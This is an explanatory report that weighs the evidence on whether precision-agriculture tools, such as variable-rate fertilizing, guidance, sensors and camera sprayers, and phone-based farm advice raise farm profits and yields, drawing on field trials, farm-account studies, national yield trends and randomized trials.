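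Field trials can compare the farmer's usual fertilizer rate, the best single rate for the field, and rates that vary between zones. Older trials often did not separate the effects of the last two. If a farmer has been applying 40 pounds too much, nearly any new plan will look profitable, but lowering the rate across the whole field would be cheaper.

For nitrogen on American corn, the part of the gain that comes from varying the rate looks small. Using ten on-farm corn experiments, economists estimated that variable rates guided by soil electrical conductivity had an expected advantage over uniform rates of about $1.81 an acre, before equipment costs. In the worked example, a farmer would gain that much if the best rates typically differed from the field's average by about 15 pounds.

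Babcock and Pautsch (1998), in *Moving from Uniform to Variable Fertilizer Rates on Iowa Corn*, simulated soils in 12 Iowa counties and found gains of the same order, $1.52 to $7.43 an acre, again before the cost of varying the rate. Yields rose by no more than half a bushel an acre, and most of the gain came from buying less fertilizer.

The project's South African wheat trials gave larger figures in 2026. le Roux, Delport and colleagues (2026), in *Can precision agriculture improve wheat profitability?*, report these improvements over the farmers' usual practice:

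| Input and strategy | Average gain in profit | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| Seed, best single rate | about 3% | about 8% |
| Seed, rates varied by zone | about 8% | about 16% |
| Fertilizer, best single rate | about 6% | about 28% |
| Fertilizer, rates varied by zone | not given ("positive trends in several fields") | not given |

Varying the seed rate thus seems to add about 5 percentage points to the gain from a better single rate. For fertilizer, le Roux and colleagues give an average only for changing the rate everywhere. The nitrogen result they stress most is also about whole fields. Wheat grown after two years of medic, a pasture plant that adds nitrogen to the soil, needed little fertilizer, while wheat grown after other cash crops often needed more than farmers were applying.

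The seed figures are probably higher than what farmers would gain in later seasons. The researchers chose the best rate for each zone from harvests they had already seen, and a plan with several rates chosen this way can never look worse than a plan with one. They report no follow-up season in which farmers used the recommended rates and earned the extra money. They also do not seem to have subtracted the cost of the equipment, since they suggest that farmers use the gains to judge whether it is worth buying. John Deere, which sells such equipment, was among the funders.

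Weather can make a fertilizer decision that works in one season fail in another, and soil maps cannot predict the weather. In the Southern Cape trial of 2023, very heavy rain late in the season probably washed nitrogen out of reach of the roots, and a second top-up of fertilizer paid off well. In a dry spring the same top-up might have been wasted. *Precision N rates for dryland farming?* (Nordblom, Hutchings and colleagues, 2019) studied variable nitrogen in south-eastern Australia and raised the possibility that differences between years outweigh differences within a field.

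One answer is to vary nitrogen only where the yield pattern is steady. Basso and Hatfield (2025) recommend using years of yield records and satellite images to sort land in the US Midwest into parts that are reliably good, reliably poor, or variable from year to year, and targeting nitrogen accordingly. This is a sensible and direct way to deal with the weather problem, but it needs a long yield history, which many farms lack. The profit curve is still flat inside the steady zones, so the case for varying nitrogen is strongest on reliably poor land, where a uniform rate can be far too high.

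### Crop sensors for nitrogen

Farmers can also account for the weather by applying only part of the nitrogen at planting and the rest in mid-season, after some of the season's rain has fallen. A leaf-greenness sensor mounted on the fertilizer applicator reads the corn or wheat, and software converts the reading into a nitrogen rate within seconds.

The results have been inconsistent. Colaço and Bramley reviewed the research in 2018 and found outcomes ranging from a loss of about $30 a hectare to a gain of about $70, or roughly −$12 to +$28 an acre. Losses can occur when a crop runs short of nutrients before the sensor pass.

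These numbers depend partly on what researchers compare the sensor with. Many trials compare it with the farmer's usual nitrogen rate. If that rate is 40 pounds too high, as in the last row of the nitrogen table, a sensor that cuts it by 40 pounds will save fertilizer and earn $12.80 an acre, but so would a farmer who made the same cut without a sensor. A fairer design adds plots at several nitrogen rates in the same field. After harvest, researchers can calculate the best rate for that field and year, and judge both the sensor and the farmer by how close they came. *Site-specific drivers of sensor-based nitrogen management* (2025), which draws on trials in farmers' own fields, examines why the technique does better on some fields than on others, which is useful to know when the average is near zero and results vary widely.

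### Less fertilizer and cleaner water

If one half of a field needs 130 pounds of nitrogen and the other needs 170, following a perfect map takes the same total amount as applying 150 everywhere, so the fertilizer bill doesn't change. Pollution could still fall, because the half that needs less no longer gets 20 pounds that its crop can't use.

Olson (1998), an economist at the University of Minnesota, noted in *Precision Agriculture* that in some field studies farmers had not reduced the total amount of fertilizer but had moved it from areas where crops responded little to areas where they responded more. Lowenberg-DeBoer wrote in 2001 that many studies showed very little change in overall fertilizer use.

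There is much less evidence on environmental benefits. A quarter of the documents in Lambert and Lowenberg-DeBoer's review mentioned possible benefits, but the reviewers found little or no data to support them. The Michigan trial provides indirect evidence. If variable-rate fertilizer application had removed the over-fertilized spots from which phosphorus escapes, soil tests should have become more even, but they were no more even after three years.

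Moving fertilizer within a field can even increase runoff. In *Potential Payoffs of Precision Farming*, Boehlje and Langemeier (2021) ask what happens if the prescription puts the highest rate on the soil nearest a stream and heavy rain follows. They expect less runoff overall but want the effect measured. North Dakota State University's advisory service for farmers says economic and environmental effects "usually are not linked" (NDSU 2023).

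Because the profit curve is flat, farmers can apply less nitrogen, which helps rivers, at little cost. In the worked example, applying 20 pounds per acre less than the most profitable rate costs a farmer $3.20 per acre and requires no map, sensor or new spreader. But applying 20 pounds too much costs the same, so a farmer worried about underfeeding the crop has little financial reason to avoid it. A water agency that wants lower nitrogen rates may get more for its money by compensating farmers for the small loss than by subsidizing the equipment.

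### Spraying only the weeds

The flat curve does not apply to weed control, because bare soil needs no weedkiller. A sprayer that skips bare soil saves the full price of the chemical there and, if it misses no weeds, loses no yield. Camera-guided sprayers such as Deere's See & Spray do this by opening only the nozzles above weeds.

The saving depends mostly on how weedy the field is. Suppose spraying a whole field costs a farmer $20 an acre in herbicide, and the camera system costs $5 an acre to use. In a clean field where the nozzles open over 30 percent of the ground, the farmer saves $14 of herbicide, or $9 after the fee. In a weedy field where they open over 80 percent, the farmer saves $4 and loses $1 after the fee. Farmers also often mix in a second herbicide that lies on the soil and stops new weeds from sprouting, and it has to cover the whole field. If it makes up half of the $20,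 the farmer saves only $7 in the clean field, or $2 after the fee.

A seller's figure for herbicide saved is hard to interpret alone, because a 70 percent saving is worth $9, $2 or nothing, depending on the herbicides in the tank and what the company charges. Averages over many customers would also overstate what later buyers save if the early buyers had the fewest weeds.

Research from before the camera sprayers is consistent with this arithmetic. Lambert and Lowenberg-DeBoer found seven economic studies of varying the treatment of weeds or other pests, and six reported a benefit. Simulated gains ranged from one cent to nearly $12 an acre, depending on the crop and the number and patchiness of the weeds. A model that Olson cites also showed larger benefits where weeds grow in patches. Two studies of farmers who used aerial photographs to decide where to spray found gains of $1.68 an acre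 on soybeans and 92 cents on wheat, apparently after subtracting costs. A third, on cotton and corn, reported $27 to $75, apparently without subtracting costs.

Cameras on the sprayer should guide spraying better than photographs taken from an airplane days earlier. The older results therefore probably understate the savings from today's machines in patchy fields, but they give no reason to expect large savings in uniformly weedy ones. A good trial of a camera sprayer would treat neighboring strips with the same products, record the weeds beforehand, and check the strips again the next year, because weeds that the cameras miss can set thousands of seeds, and the effect appears a season later.

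### What a trial leaves out

Trials run under better conditions than most farms offer and seldom last more than a few seasons, and the farmers who volunteer for them are likely to be better managers than their neighbors. On the other hand, Olson complained that the tools were changing so quickly that studies were often out of date before publication.

Strip trials also reveal little about the time it takes to learn the software. Few of the early studies counted that time, which doesn't shrink with the size of the trial plot. Griffin and colleagues point out that a person who has learned to read yield maps for 2,000 acres can probably read them for 20,000. Larger farms also spread machinery costs over more land. In one simulation in the 2000 review, variable-rate fertilizing lost between $73 and $108 a hectare on 50 hectares, while on 200 hectares the results ranged from a loss of $18 to a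 gain of $17.

Yield monitors are the clearest example of the limits of field trials. A farmer might use one to find the best corn hybrid and then plant it on every field, so the benefit appears across the whole farm and not in any one strip. In 2001 Lowenberg-DeBoer considered a farmer with 2,000 acres of corn and soybeans who spent about $7,000 on a yield monitor and GPS. The equipment would pay for itself in the first year if its records led to seed choices that added one bushel an acre. Only whole-farm records can show whether farmers got that bushel.

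## What farm accounts and national statistics show

Farm accounts include the costs and benefits that strip trials leave out, but farmers decide for themselves whether to buy digital tools, and those who buy them differ from those who don't.

### Who buys the tools

Suppose a county has 100 large farms that earn $360 an acre and 100 small ones that earn $300, and that a guidance system changes nobody's profit. If 80 of the large farms and 20 of the small ones own the system, its owners earn an average of $348 an acre and the other farms earn $312. A researcher who compares the two groups without accounting for farm size will wrongly attribute the $36 difference to the system.

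*Farm Profits and Adoption of Precision Agriculture* (Schimmelpfennig, 2016) analyzed 1,360 farms from USDA's 2010 survey of corn growers. Farms that used GPS mapping, guidance or variable-rate equipment earned $66 an acre more in operating profit than the other farms. Operating profit is the value of the crop minus running costs such as seed, fertilizer and fuel. But the farms using the technology also had 479 more acres on average, and large corn farms tend to earn more per acre with or without GPS.

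Researchers can measure acreage and adjust for it, but skill is much harder to adjust for, and the managers who plant on time and keep careful records are often the ones who buy yield monitors. Profit can also come before adoption, since a farmer who has just had two good years has the money for new equipment.

### Estimates from a single year

Schimmelpfennig tried to adjust for these differences with a pair of linked equations. One predicts which farms will adopt a tool, based on their size, their target yield and whether they test their soil. The other predicts profit. If farms that seemed unlikely to adopt the tool do so and also earn more than expected, the model attributes the extra profit to a hidden advantage, such as skill, rather than to the tool.

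The dollar amounts in the results table come from applying each percentage to the average farm in the sample, which had operating profit of $343 an acre and net returns of $85 an acre. Net returns are operating profit minus overhead, which includes machinery, land and the farmer's own time.

| Tool | Gain in operating profit | Per acre | Gain in net returns | Per acre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPS soil or yield mapping | 2.8% | $9.60 | 1.8% | $1.50 |
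| Guidance | 2.5% | $8.60 | 1.5% | $1.30 |
| Variable-rate application | 1.1% | $3.80 | 1.1% | $0.90 |

The largest gain is only about a seventh of the $66 gap. Adopters also seemed to spend $2 to $22 less an acre on seed, fertilizer, pesticide and fuel, but these costs no longer helped explain adoption or profit once the model accounted for the kind of farm.

The drop from operating profit to net returns reflects the cost of owning the tools. Among farms with more than 1,200 acres of cropland, those with guidance used $3.46 an acre less unpaid family labor, valued at what the operator could earn elsewhere, but their machinery costs were $4.90 an acre higher. This simple comparison doesn't correct for skill, but it suggests that equipment costs offset much of the value of the time guidance saves.

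Variable-rate application has the smallest effect, which is consistent with the field trials. The gain would have been far larger, over $100 an acre, if it had raised yields by the 18 percent that Goldman Sachs analysts later assumed for precise fertilizing. That figure is 18 percent of the value of the average farm's corn, which was more than $600 an acre, since the farm had $343 an acre left after spending roughly $270 on the main inputs. The analysts were counting on sensors and software that hardly anyone had in 2010, so the comparison covers only the older equipment.

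The USDA estimates are less certain than their precision implies. In the operating-profit equations, the estimated effects of all three tools were negative until Schimmelpfennig corrected for farm size, which the model had counted twice. He was reassured that the net-returns equations, which needed no such correction, gave results within about a percentage point. This agreement is only partly reassuring, because both sets of equations use the same farms, year and method. A gain of 1 to 3 percent and no gain are both reasonable readings of this evidence.

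DeLay, Thompson and Mintert (2022), in *Precision agriculture technology adoption and technical efficiency*, found a much larger difference in the 2016 round of the same survey. They argued that tools work in combination, so they had a computer sort farms into four groups by their tools and data practices. They then estimated each farm's technical efficiency, which is its harvest as a share of the most it could have grown with the same land, labor, machinery, fertilizer and pesticide.

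| Group | What most of its farms did | Average corn acres | Bushels per acre | Technical efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laggards | Used none of the tools | 278 | 170 | 0.77 |
| Late majority | Had a yield monitor but made no maps | 550 | 172 | 0.80 |
| Early majority | Made yield maps and used guidance | 931 | 190 | 0.85 |
| Innovators | Used these, soil maps and variable-rate fertilizer | 1,485 | 194 | 0.86 |

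With education, experience and land tenure adjusted for, the innovators grew about 16 percent more corn than the laggards from the same inputs. The largest efficiency gain is between the two middle groups, where farms begin to map their yields and many more use guidance. From the early majority to the innovators, soil mapping spreads to nearly every farm and the share using variable-rate fertilizer more than doubles, but technical efficiency rises by only 0.01.

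DeLay and colleagues warn that the tools may not have caused these gaps, because natural farming ability may influence which group a farmer ends up in. Soil probably contributes too. The model controls for region and irrigation but not field quality, and a farmer on deep, well-drained ground will harvest more from the same fertilizer and have more money for equipment. When the economists entered 18 tools and practices separately, none had a statistically significant link with efficiency. An earlier analysis by McFadden, on which they built, found that yield maps were associated with higher efficiency and soil maps with lower efficiency.

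Technical efficiency also ignores prices. A farm can get a very large harvest out of expensive inputs, score well, and lose money.

### Following the same farms

Comparing each farm with itself over time is a better way to account for the manager's skill. If that skill stays the same from year to year, it can't explain a change that follows the arrival of a guidance system. *Farm Efficiency and Precision Agriculture Technology* (Fiechter, Brewer and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison using the accounts of 570 farms in the Kansas Farm Management Association from 2002 to 2022, a total of 7,245 yearly records, or almost 13 per farm.

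Their efficiency score is the least a farm could have spent to earn its revenue, divided by what it actually spent. The economists estimated that minimum by finding the cheapest mix of land, labor, capital and other inputs that would have brought in the same revenue, judging by the best farms in the data that year. For example, a farm that used $1 million of inputs scores 0.3 if the best farms could have earned the same revenue with $300,000. The median farm scored between 0.2 and 0.35, depending on the year. Scores this low are normal because the method compares each farm with the best performers and counts the full value of its machinery and other capital as an input each year.

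The score rises if a tool brings in more revenue for the same inputs or the same revenue for fewer. It therefore includes indirect benefits, such as a less tired farmer managing the cattle better. The tool's price counts against the score. Comparing farms only within the same year removes most of the effect of droughts and price booms.

Fiechter and colleagues tested seventeen combinations of six tools: yield monitors, guidance, section control, grid soil sampling, variable-rate fertilizer, and variable-rate seed. They compared the years in which a farm used a combination with the years in which the same farm used none of these tools. On average, overall scores were higher with only two of the combinations, by 2.2 percentage points with guidance alone and by 3.9 points with a yield monitor and grid soil sampling.

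For the farm in the example, a rise from 0.300 to 0.322 means earning the same revenue with about $930,000 of inputs instead of $1 million. These gains are unlikely to be due to chance, since a study that tested seventeen useless tools would find a result this strong only about one time in six.

The gain from guidance came from a better mix of inputs and a better match between the farm's size and its equipment, as one would expect from straighter steering.

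The other gain is harder to explain. If soil tests and yield records produced it, farms that also had guidance and section control should have gained at least as much, but on average they showed no significant improvement. The extra equipment may have cost more than it earned, or the few farms with only those two tools may have been unusual. The study included any combination of tools that made up at least 0.5 percent of the records, which could be as few as 37 records.

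Less efficient farms did better. In the bottom quarter, five of the seventeen combinations went with gains:

- guidance alone (2.1 points);
- a yield monitor and grid sampling (5.9 points);
- those two tools with guidance and section control;
- those four tools with variable-rate fertilizer;
- all six tools.

For farms at the median only guidance helped, and for those in the top quarter none of the tools did. Fiechter interprets this as catching up, in which the technology closed management gaps that better-run farms had already closed by other means. Weak farms that bought the tools remained well behind the best. Another explanation is that a struggling farm that buys a full set of equipment may also be changing much else, for example because a daughter has taken over from her father. Comparing a farm with itself over time removes only the differences between farms that stay constant, so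 it would not rule this out.

Fiechter and colleagues caution that their results are correlations. Guidance often arrives with a new tractor, which may account for some of the measured effect. They also note that their estimates are averages over all the years of use, which hides any slow start while farmers learn, and that unusual weather and local prices add noise that probably makes the effects look smaller than they are. They add that the tools they studied have been on sale for decades, so the results don't cover newer software that combines data from these tools.

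### More tools or more money

Data from Nebraska farms show that a large, statistically strong result can be misleading. In a master's thesis, *Has the Usage of Precision Agriculture Technologies Actually Led to Increased Profits*, Castle (2016) matched the accounts of 59 farms from 1995 to 2014 with a survey of when they had started using each of ten technologies. Each additional technology was associated with $43,616 more net farm income a year, and the probability of seeing such a strong link by chance was below one in 10,000.

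Taken literally, this means that five tools add about $218,000 a year to a farm's income, slightly more than the $216,000 that the average farm in the sample earned in total in 2014. The estimate almost certainly reflects farm size and timing. Average income in the group rose from $42,000 in 1995 to $481,000 in 2011 as crop prices soared, and farmers bought most of the equipment during those years. Castle removed the part of the boom that was common to all farms, but a farm with 4,000 acres gains far more from high corn prices than one with 800, and it also buys more tools.

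The effect nearly disappears in ratios, which are less sensitive to farm size. Each additional tool was associated with about 1 percentage point less of income going to operating expenses and about 1 point more remaining as net income. The first result was only weakly significant, and the second was not significant.

Castle compared farms before and after they adopted their first tool and estimated that income rose by $15,264, but the estimate was so uncertain that the true change could easily have been zero or negative. By 2014, 56 of the 59 farms used at least one tool, so only three were left to compare them with.

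Castle did find that each extra year of use was associated with higher income from about the fifth year to the nineteenth, but not reliably in the first four. This may be because a yield monitor is of little use until it has recorded several harvests. A simpler explanation could also be that ambitious farmers bought early and kept expanding. In *Precision Ag Adoption And Profitability* (2017), CropWatch, the University of Nebraska's farm advice service, concluded that the overall effect on profit "remains unclear".

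An earlier study by Dhoubhadel, which Fiechter and colleagues cite, used records from some of the same Kansas farms and also found no long-run link between precision tools and profit.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree mainly about large sets of tools, which are associated with much higher efficiency in the work of DeLay and colleagues but with no average gain in overall efficiency in Kansas. Guidance performs best in both the USDA estimates and the Kansas study. Variable-rate application has the weakest effect in the USDA estimates, and no combination that includes it raised the average Kansas farm's overall efficiency.

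The results differ partly because the studies measure different things. DeLay and colleagues count bushels, while the Kansas score compares revenue with cost. But the choice of measure doesn't explain most of the gap, because Fiechter and colleagues also calculated a narrower score for how well farms turn inputs into output, which is close to technical efficiency, and only one of the seventeen combinations gained significantly on it. Differences in skill and soil probably explain more, because they inflate the gains estimated by comparing different farms and largely cancel out when a farm is compared with itself.

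The farms differ too. The survey of corn growers covers the whole country, including the rainy Corn Belt, while many Kansas farms combine crops with cattle in a drier climate. Farm management association members also choose to join and tend to run larger farms, so they may already have been doing well without the tools.

Comparing a farm with itself is biased the other way, toward understating the gain. In 2015 the Kansas farmers reported which tools they had used since 2002, and some must have misremembered the dates. If a farmer bought guidance in 2008 but wrote down 2011, three years with guidance count as years without it, which shrinks the measured gain. Slow learning can shrink it too, because the method compares new users partly with farms that adopted earlier, and those farms may still be improving.

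The true gain for an average farm is therefore probably between zero and the few percent of operating profit in the USDA estimates, and for guidance systems it is probably above zero.

### Corn yields since the 1990s

If precision tools had transformed farming, national harvests might reflect it. The average US corn yield was 179.3 bushels an acre in 2024 and a record 186.5 in 2025 (Farm Policy News, *USDA Says 2025 Corn Production Hit 17 Billion Bushels*, 2026). USDA's November forecast for 2026 was 179.6 (DTN Progressive Farmer, *USDA Lowers Corn Yield to 179.6 BPA*, 2026).

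Corn yields in any single year depend heavily on the weather, so economists fit a trend line. The trend has risen by 1.88 bushels an acre a year since 1996, around the time the tools went on sale, according to the Iowa Farm Bureau's *USDA Releases Delayed November WASDE after Skipping October Report*. It rose by 1.9 bushels a year from 1946 to 2000, according to Choices' *A Slowdown in U.S. Crop Yield Growth*. Yields have therefore risen at about the same pace since the tools went on sale as they did before.

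Yields rise by a steady 1.88 bushels a year, so their percentage growth slows each year. It is now about 1 percent. The Goldman Sachs forecast of a 70 percent increase by 2050 implies growth of about 1.6 percent a year, or 3 bushels at today's yields.

The gap is even wider because the analysts also expected better seed to add about 2 bushels a year. With steady growth from their starting point of 165 bushels, corn would have reached about 190 in 2025 from the tools alone and about 210 with better seed. The actual yield was a record 186.5 bushels. Since 1996, yields have risen at roughly the rate the analysts expected from seed alone. The forecast runs to 2050, but nearly all of the promised growth has yet to occur.

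Seed companies have made similar forecasts. In 2008 Monsanto, then one of the largest, predicted that corn yields would reach 300 bushels per acre by 2030. Irwin (2023) pointed out in *Corn Trend Yield* that the trend should have been close to 250 by 2023, but was far below that.

*Corn Yield Gains Due to Genetic and Management Improvements*, from the seed company Pioneer, attributes 70 to 75 percent of the rise in corn yields to breeding, though it notes that the effects of breeding and management can't be fully separated. That estimate leaves about half a bushel a year for all changes in how farmers grow corn, including denser planting, better weed control, and precision tools.

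Growth in broader measures has not sped up either. USDA's index of farm productivity, which divides total output by all the land, labor, machinery and materials used, has grown by roughly 1.5 percent a year since 1948, and more slowly in this century than in the last. The index reflects the benefits of guidance better than yields do, because guidance saves time and fuel more than it adds grain.

According to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, the world's average cereal yield rose from about 1.4 tonnes a hectare in 1961 to 2.9 in the mid-1990s and 4.2 in the early 2020s. Yields grew about 2 percent a year before the tools spread and 1.4 percent a year afterward. The later rate is close to what Goldman Sachs forecast, but much of that growth came from countries where almost nobody used precision equipment.

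### What a trend can hide

National yields can't reveal a small benefit. If guidance raised yields by 2 percent and spread to half of all corn acres over 20 years, it would add 1 percent to the national yield, or about 1.8 bushels per acre. That is less than a tenth of a bushel a year. Between 2025 and 2026, the yield is expected to fall by about 7 bushels, mostly for reasons unrelated to technology.

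For the same reason, experts read the trend differently. Nielsen (2023), in *Historical Corn Grain Yields in the U.S.*, finds only two major shifts in the trend since records began in 1866. Yields began their long rise in the late 1930s, as farmers were switching to hybrid corn, and the rise became steeper in the 1950s. Irwin, however, sees a small increase in the trend over the decade to 2023. If Irwin is right, precision tools may have contributed, but so may seed. A run of summers without a severe drought would produce much the same pattern in yields.

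Supporters of precision farming can reasonably reply to the flat trend that yield growth might have slowed without the tools. Gains from breeding may be getting harder to find, hot summers may do more damage than they used to, and new equipment may have made up the difference. Yield statistics cannot rule this out, because nobody can observe what American farmers would have harvested without GPS.

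The larger the slowdown this reply requires, the less plausible it is. Between 2005 and 2016, farmers began using variable-rate equipment on another 26 percent of corn acres. If the equipment had raised yields by 18 percent on those acres, it would have added nearly 8 bushels per acre to the national average. For the trend to stay straight, something else would have had to lower the average by that much over the same period. If the equipment raised yields by 1 percent, the gain would be less than half a bushel, which many other things could have offset.

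## Randomized trials of digital advice to small farmers

Most small farms in Africa and South Asia have no tractor, so they cannot use satellite-guided steering, but many of their owners have a phone. Development agencies hoped that phones would transform these farms by supplying expert advice, which few of the farmers get. *Realizing the potential of digital development* (Fabregas, Kremer and Schilbach, 2019), a review in *Science*, estimates that two billion people live in such farming households. Governments in poorer countries employ about 400,000 extension agents to advise them, and many countries have fewer than one agent per 1,000 farmers. In India, only 6 percent of farmers reported getting any advice from an agent in the past year.

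### A forecast for 2030

*The Digitalisation of African Agriculture Report 2018-2019* (Tsan, Totapally and colleagues, 2019), published in September 2019 by the development agency CTA and the consulting firm Dalberg Advisors, counted 33 million farmers and herders registered with digital services. Michael Hailu, a coauthor, told a conference in Accra that 200 million would be registered by 2030, according to GGEA's *Digitisation can leapfrog African agricultural productivity*. Modern Ghana's *Experts call for new alliance for digitalisation*, covering the same conference, gave a forecast of 250 million, to be reached "only with coordinated efforts".

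Growing from 33 million to 200 million in eleven years takes growth of about 18 percent a year. Rural 21's *The digitalisation of African agriculture report 2018-2019* puts actual growth over the previous three years at 44 percent a year, which, if continued, would have passed 200 million by about 2024. Unlike many forecasts for precision farming, this one allowed for a sharp slowdown.

A weakness of the total of 33 million registered farmers is that it counts everyone whose details are in a service's database. The 20 largest services held nearly 80 percent of the registrations, so a few sign-up drives could change the total substantially. The "six per cent penetration" that Modern Ghana reported appears to be a share of potential revenue, though it is easy to misread as a share of farmers. Future Farming's *Huge potential for digitalisation in African agriculture* gives revenue of $143 million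 in a market that could be worth $2.6 billion, which is 5.5 percent. The 33 million registered farmers were 13 percent of the 250 million that the services might reach.

Cole, Goldberg and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of digital agricultural extension service*, found that 94 percent of the farmers invited to use a phone advice service in the Indian state of Odisha did so in the first year. The average farmer answered 55 percent of the advice calls and listened to 52 percent of each answered call, and so heard about 29 percent of the advice. A count of active users could therefore include nearly all the farmers or a small minority, depending on how much listening counts as active use.

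Nobody can check the African forecast until 2030. Even if 200 million farmers have registered by then, the number registered will not show whether any of them harvested more.

### Why researchers use a lottery

Farmers who sign up for advice differ from those who don't, just as buyers of guidance systems differ from non-buyers. *Adoption impact and heterogeneity of mobile agricultural advisory technologies among smallholder farmers* (2025) surveyed 795 rice growers in Nigeria and matched users of RiceAdvice, a phone app, with non-users who had similar recorded characteristics. The users harvested 1,907 kilograms more per hectare.

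*One Size Fits All?* reports on a randomized trial of an app that gives Nigerian rice growers individual advice on fertilizing. Households that received the advice raised their yields by 7 percent and profits by 10 percent. A 7 percent gain would explain the gap of 1,907 kilograms a hectare between users and non-users only if the normal harvest were about 27 tonnes a hectare, more than six times India's average. Most of the gap must therefore have come from something else, such as better water, more cash or more ambition.

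Matching can account only for recorded differences between farmers. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in everything, including traits nobody measured. Researchers then compare all the farmers who were offered the service with all those who were not, whether or not they used it. If researchers dropped the farmers who ignored the calls, the group offered the service would again be keener, on average, than the other group.

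The drawback is that small effects are hard to see. The number of farmers needed in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s ÷ d)²,

where s is the standard deviation of yields between farms and d is the gain, both as a share of the average yield. If s is 50 percent and d is 4 percent, n is 2,450, or 4,900 farmers in all. Detecting a 20 percent gain takes only about 100 per group. Good records of earlier harvests reduce these numbers, while choosing whole villages instead of single farmers raises them.

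### Two early trials in India

In the best-known early success, fishermen in India used phones to compare prices while still at sea and landed their catch where buyers paid most. Their profits rose by 8 percent and consumers paid 4 percent less, according to Fabregas, Kremer and Schilbach.

Fafchamps and Minten (2012), in *Impact of SMS-Based Agricultural Information on Indian Farmers*, tested whether information sent by phone helped crop farmers, in a trial of 933 farmers in 100 villages of Maharashtra. Some received Reuters Market Light, a commercial service that texted prices, weather and crop advice and cost about $1.50 a month in 2009, according to J-PAL's *Improving Price Negotiations and Profits through SMS-based Agricultural Information for Farmers*. Farmers who got the texts said they had used them in several decisions. There was some evidence that they chose markets differently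 and graded their crops more, but these effects were small. They did not receive higher prices on average, and neither their growing practices nor their crop losses changed.

Cole and Fernando (2020), in *'Mobile'ising Agricultural Advice*, tested Avaaj Otalo, a phone service for cotton growers in Gujarat. It sent them a weekly recorded message and let them call in free with questions, which agronomists answered in recorded messages. The trial divided 1,200 households in 40 villages into three equal groups. One got the phone service, one got the service and a yearly in-person session, and one got neither.

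Nearly 90 percent of the farmers with access called in, and the average farmer used the service for almost seven hours over two years. Farmers with access spent more than the control group on seeds and irrigation, by 20 and 15 percent of the control group's initial spending. They also followed more of the recommendations for cotton, but this result was not statistically significant after adjusting for the number of outcomes tested. The trial found no systematic gain in yields or profit.

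*'Mobile'izing Agricultural Advice* (Cole and Fernando 2016), a draft on the same trial, was far more optimistic. It reported that cumin yields rose by 28 percent, that cotton yields rose by 8.6 percent among farmers who got reminders, and that each dollar spent returned $10. The summary of the published version includes none of these figures. Anyone who cited them as evidence from a randomized trial would have been relying on the draft's noisiest estimates. In the published version, Cole and Fernando write that the study was probably too small to detect effects on yield. By the formula above, detecting a 4 percent gain would require about four times the trial's 1,200 households.

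### Pooling the trials

Combining trials is one way around small samples. Fabregas, Kremer and Schilbach pooled eight estimates from six studies and found that digital advice raised yields by about 4 percent. The evidence for phones alone is thinner, because only four of the estimates come from services delivered purely by phone. Two are from text-message trials with Kenyan sugarcane growers and two are from different seasons of the Gujarat trial. The other four come from programs in Uganda, Nigeria and Ghana in which somebody also visited the farmer, although those programs did no better on average than the phone-only services.

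The largest test of text messages measured purchases, not harvests. *Digital Information Provision and Behavior Change* (Fabregas, Kremer and colleagues, 2025) reports six experiments with 128,000 maize farmers in Kenya and Rwanda between 2015 and 2019. The texts recommended lime, which reduces soil acidity, and in four of the experiments they also recommended particular fertilizers. The economists tracked who followed the advice through sales records and discount coupons redeemed in shops.

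The messages multiplied the odds of following the advice by 1.22, with a margin of error from 1.16 to 1.29. If 10 in 100 farmers would have bought lime anyway, about 12 in 100 would buy it after receiving the messages. The average effect was about 2 percentage points. Some of the six experiments found a statistically significant effect and others did not, but chance could explain the differences between their results.

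Sending a message a second time helped a little. Details about local soil, more persuasive wording and a follow-up phone call did not measurably change purchases. The effect of the texts faded after one season unless farmers got new messages, so the texts probably worked partly as reminders.

Surveys alone can exaggerate what a service achieves. In two of the programs, surveys showed a larger effect on lime use than the coupon records did. Some farmers had bought lime elsewhere, but others may have told the interviewer what they thought the interviewer wanted to hear. Among farmers who said they had bought lime at a shop but had redeemed no coupon, 17 percent named a shop that had not stocked it, compared with 9 percent of the others.

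### A small gain at a tiny cost

The messages led only two more farmers per 100 to buy lime, but three messages at 1 cent each cost $3 per 100 farmers, or $1.50 per extra buyer. Field days, where growers gather to look at test plots, cost $38 to $46 per farmer persuaded, even with only a fifth of the expense charged to lime.

Fabregas and colleagues did not measure yields, so they used farm experiments in the region to estimate the benefit. Ten kilograms of lime added about 10 kilograms of maize, worth $2.10 after costs. The table gives the results per farmer texted for one season. Its lime profits, in cents, are calculated from the ratios they published.

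| | Lime | Fertilizer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Extra profit per farmer texted | $0.25 | $0.07 | $0.32 |
| Cost at 1 cent a message | $0.03 | $0.04 | $0.07 |
| Profit per dollar at that cost | $8 | $1.75 | about $5 |
| Cost at a tenth of a cent, in bulk | $0.003 | $0.004 | $0.007 |
| Profit per dollar at that cost | $83 | $18 | $46 |

The text-message program returned $46 for each dollar spent, but the farmer gained only 32 cents. A ministry that paid for the messages would have made a good investment, even though a promise that they would transform maize farming would have been very wrong.

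The ratio leaves out the cost of setting up and running the service. If that cost were $200,000 a season, a program with a net gain of 31 cents per farmer would need about 640,000 farmers to break even, so it would have to operate well beyond a single district to be worthwhile. The estimated benefit also depends on farm experiments whose results varied widely by location. In Kenya, lime raised yields by anywhere from 5 to 75 percent.

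Text messages cost very little compared with variable-rate fertilizing, so almost none of the gain goes to covering their cost. But a high ratio of benefits to costs does not make messages the best way to change a region's farming. Paying field officers 50 cents for each farmer who bought lime cost $1.88 per extra buyer, slightly more than the texts, but raised the share of buyers by 13 percentage points, compared with 2 for the texts.

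### A service for a whole state

The Odisha trial measured how a government phone advice service that reached millions affected harvests. Cole and colleagues recruited 13,675 rice farmers who were interested in phone advice and offered the service to a randomly chosen half. The service sends weekly recorded messages tailored to each farmer's crop, land and district, and answers farmers' recorded questions within a few days.

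Over the 2021 and 2022 seasons, farmers with the service harvested 4.12 percent more rice than those without it, and their yield per hectare was 1.74 percent higher. The harvest estimate is more certain than the yield estimate. Most of the benefit came in bad weather. Farmers with the service harvested 9 percent more where heavy rain flooded fields in the first year, and were 21 percent less likely to lose more than half their crop where it was too dry in the second. The service gave no advantage where rivers flooded suddenly.

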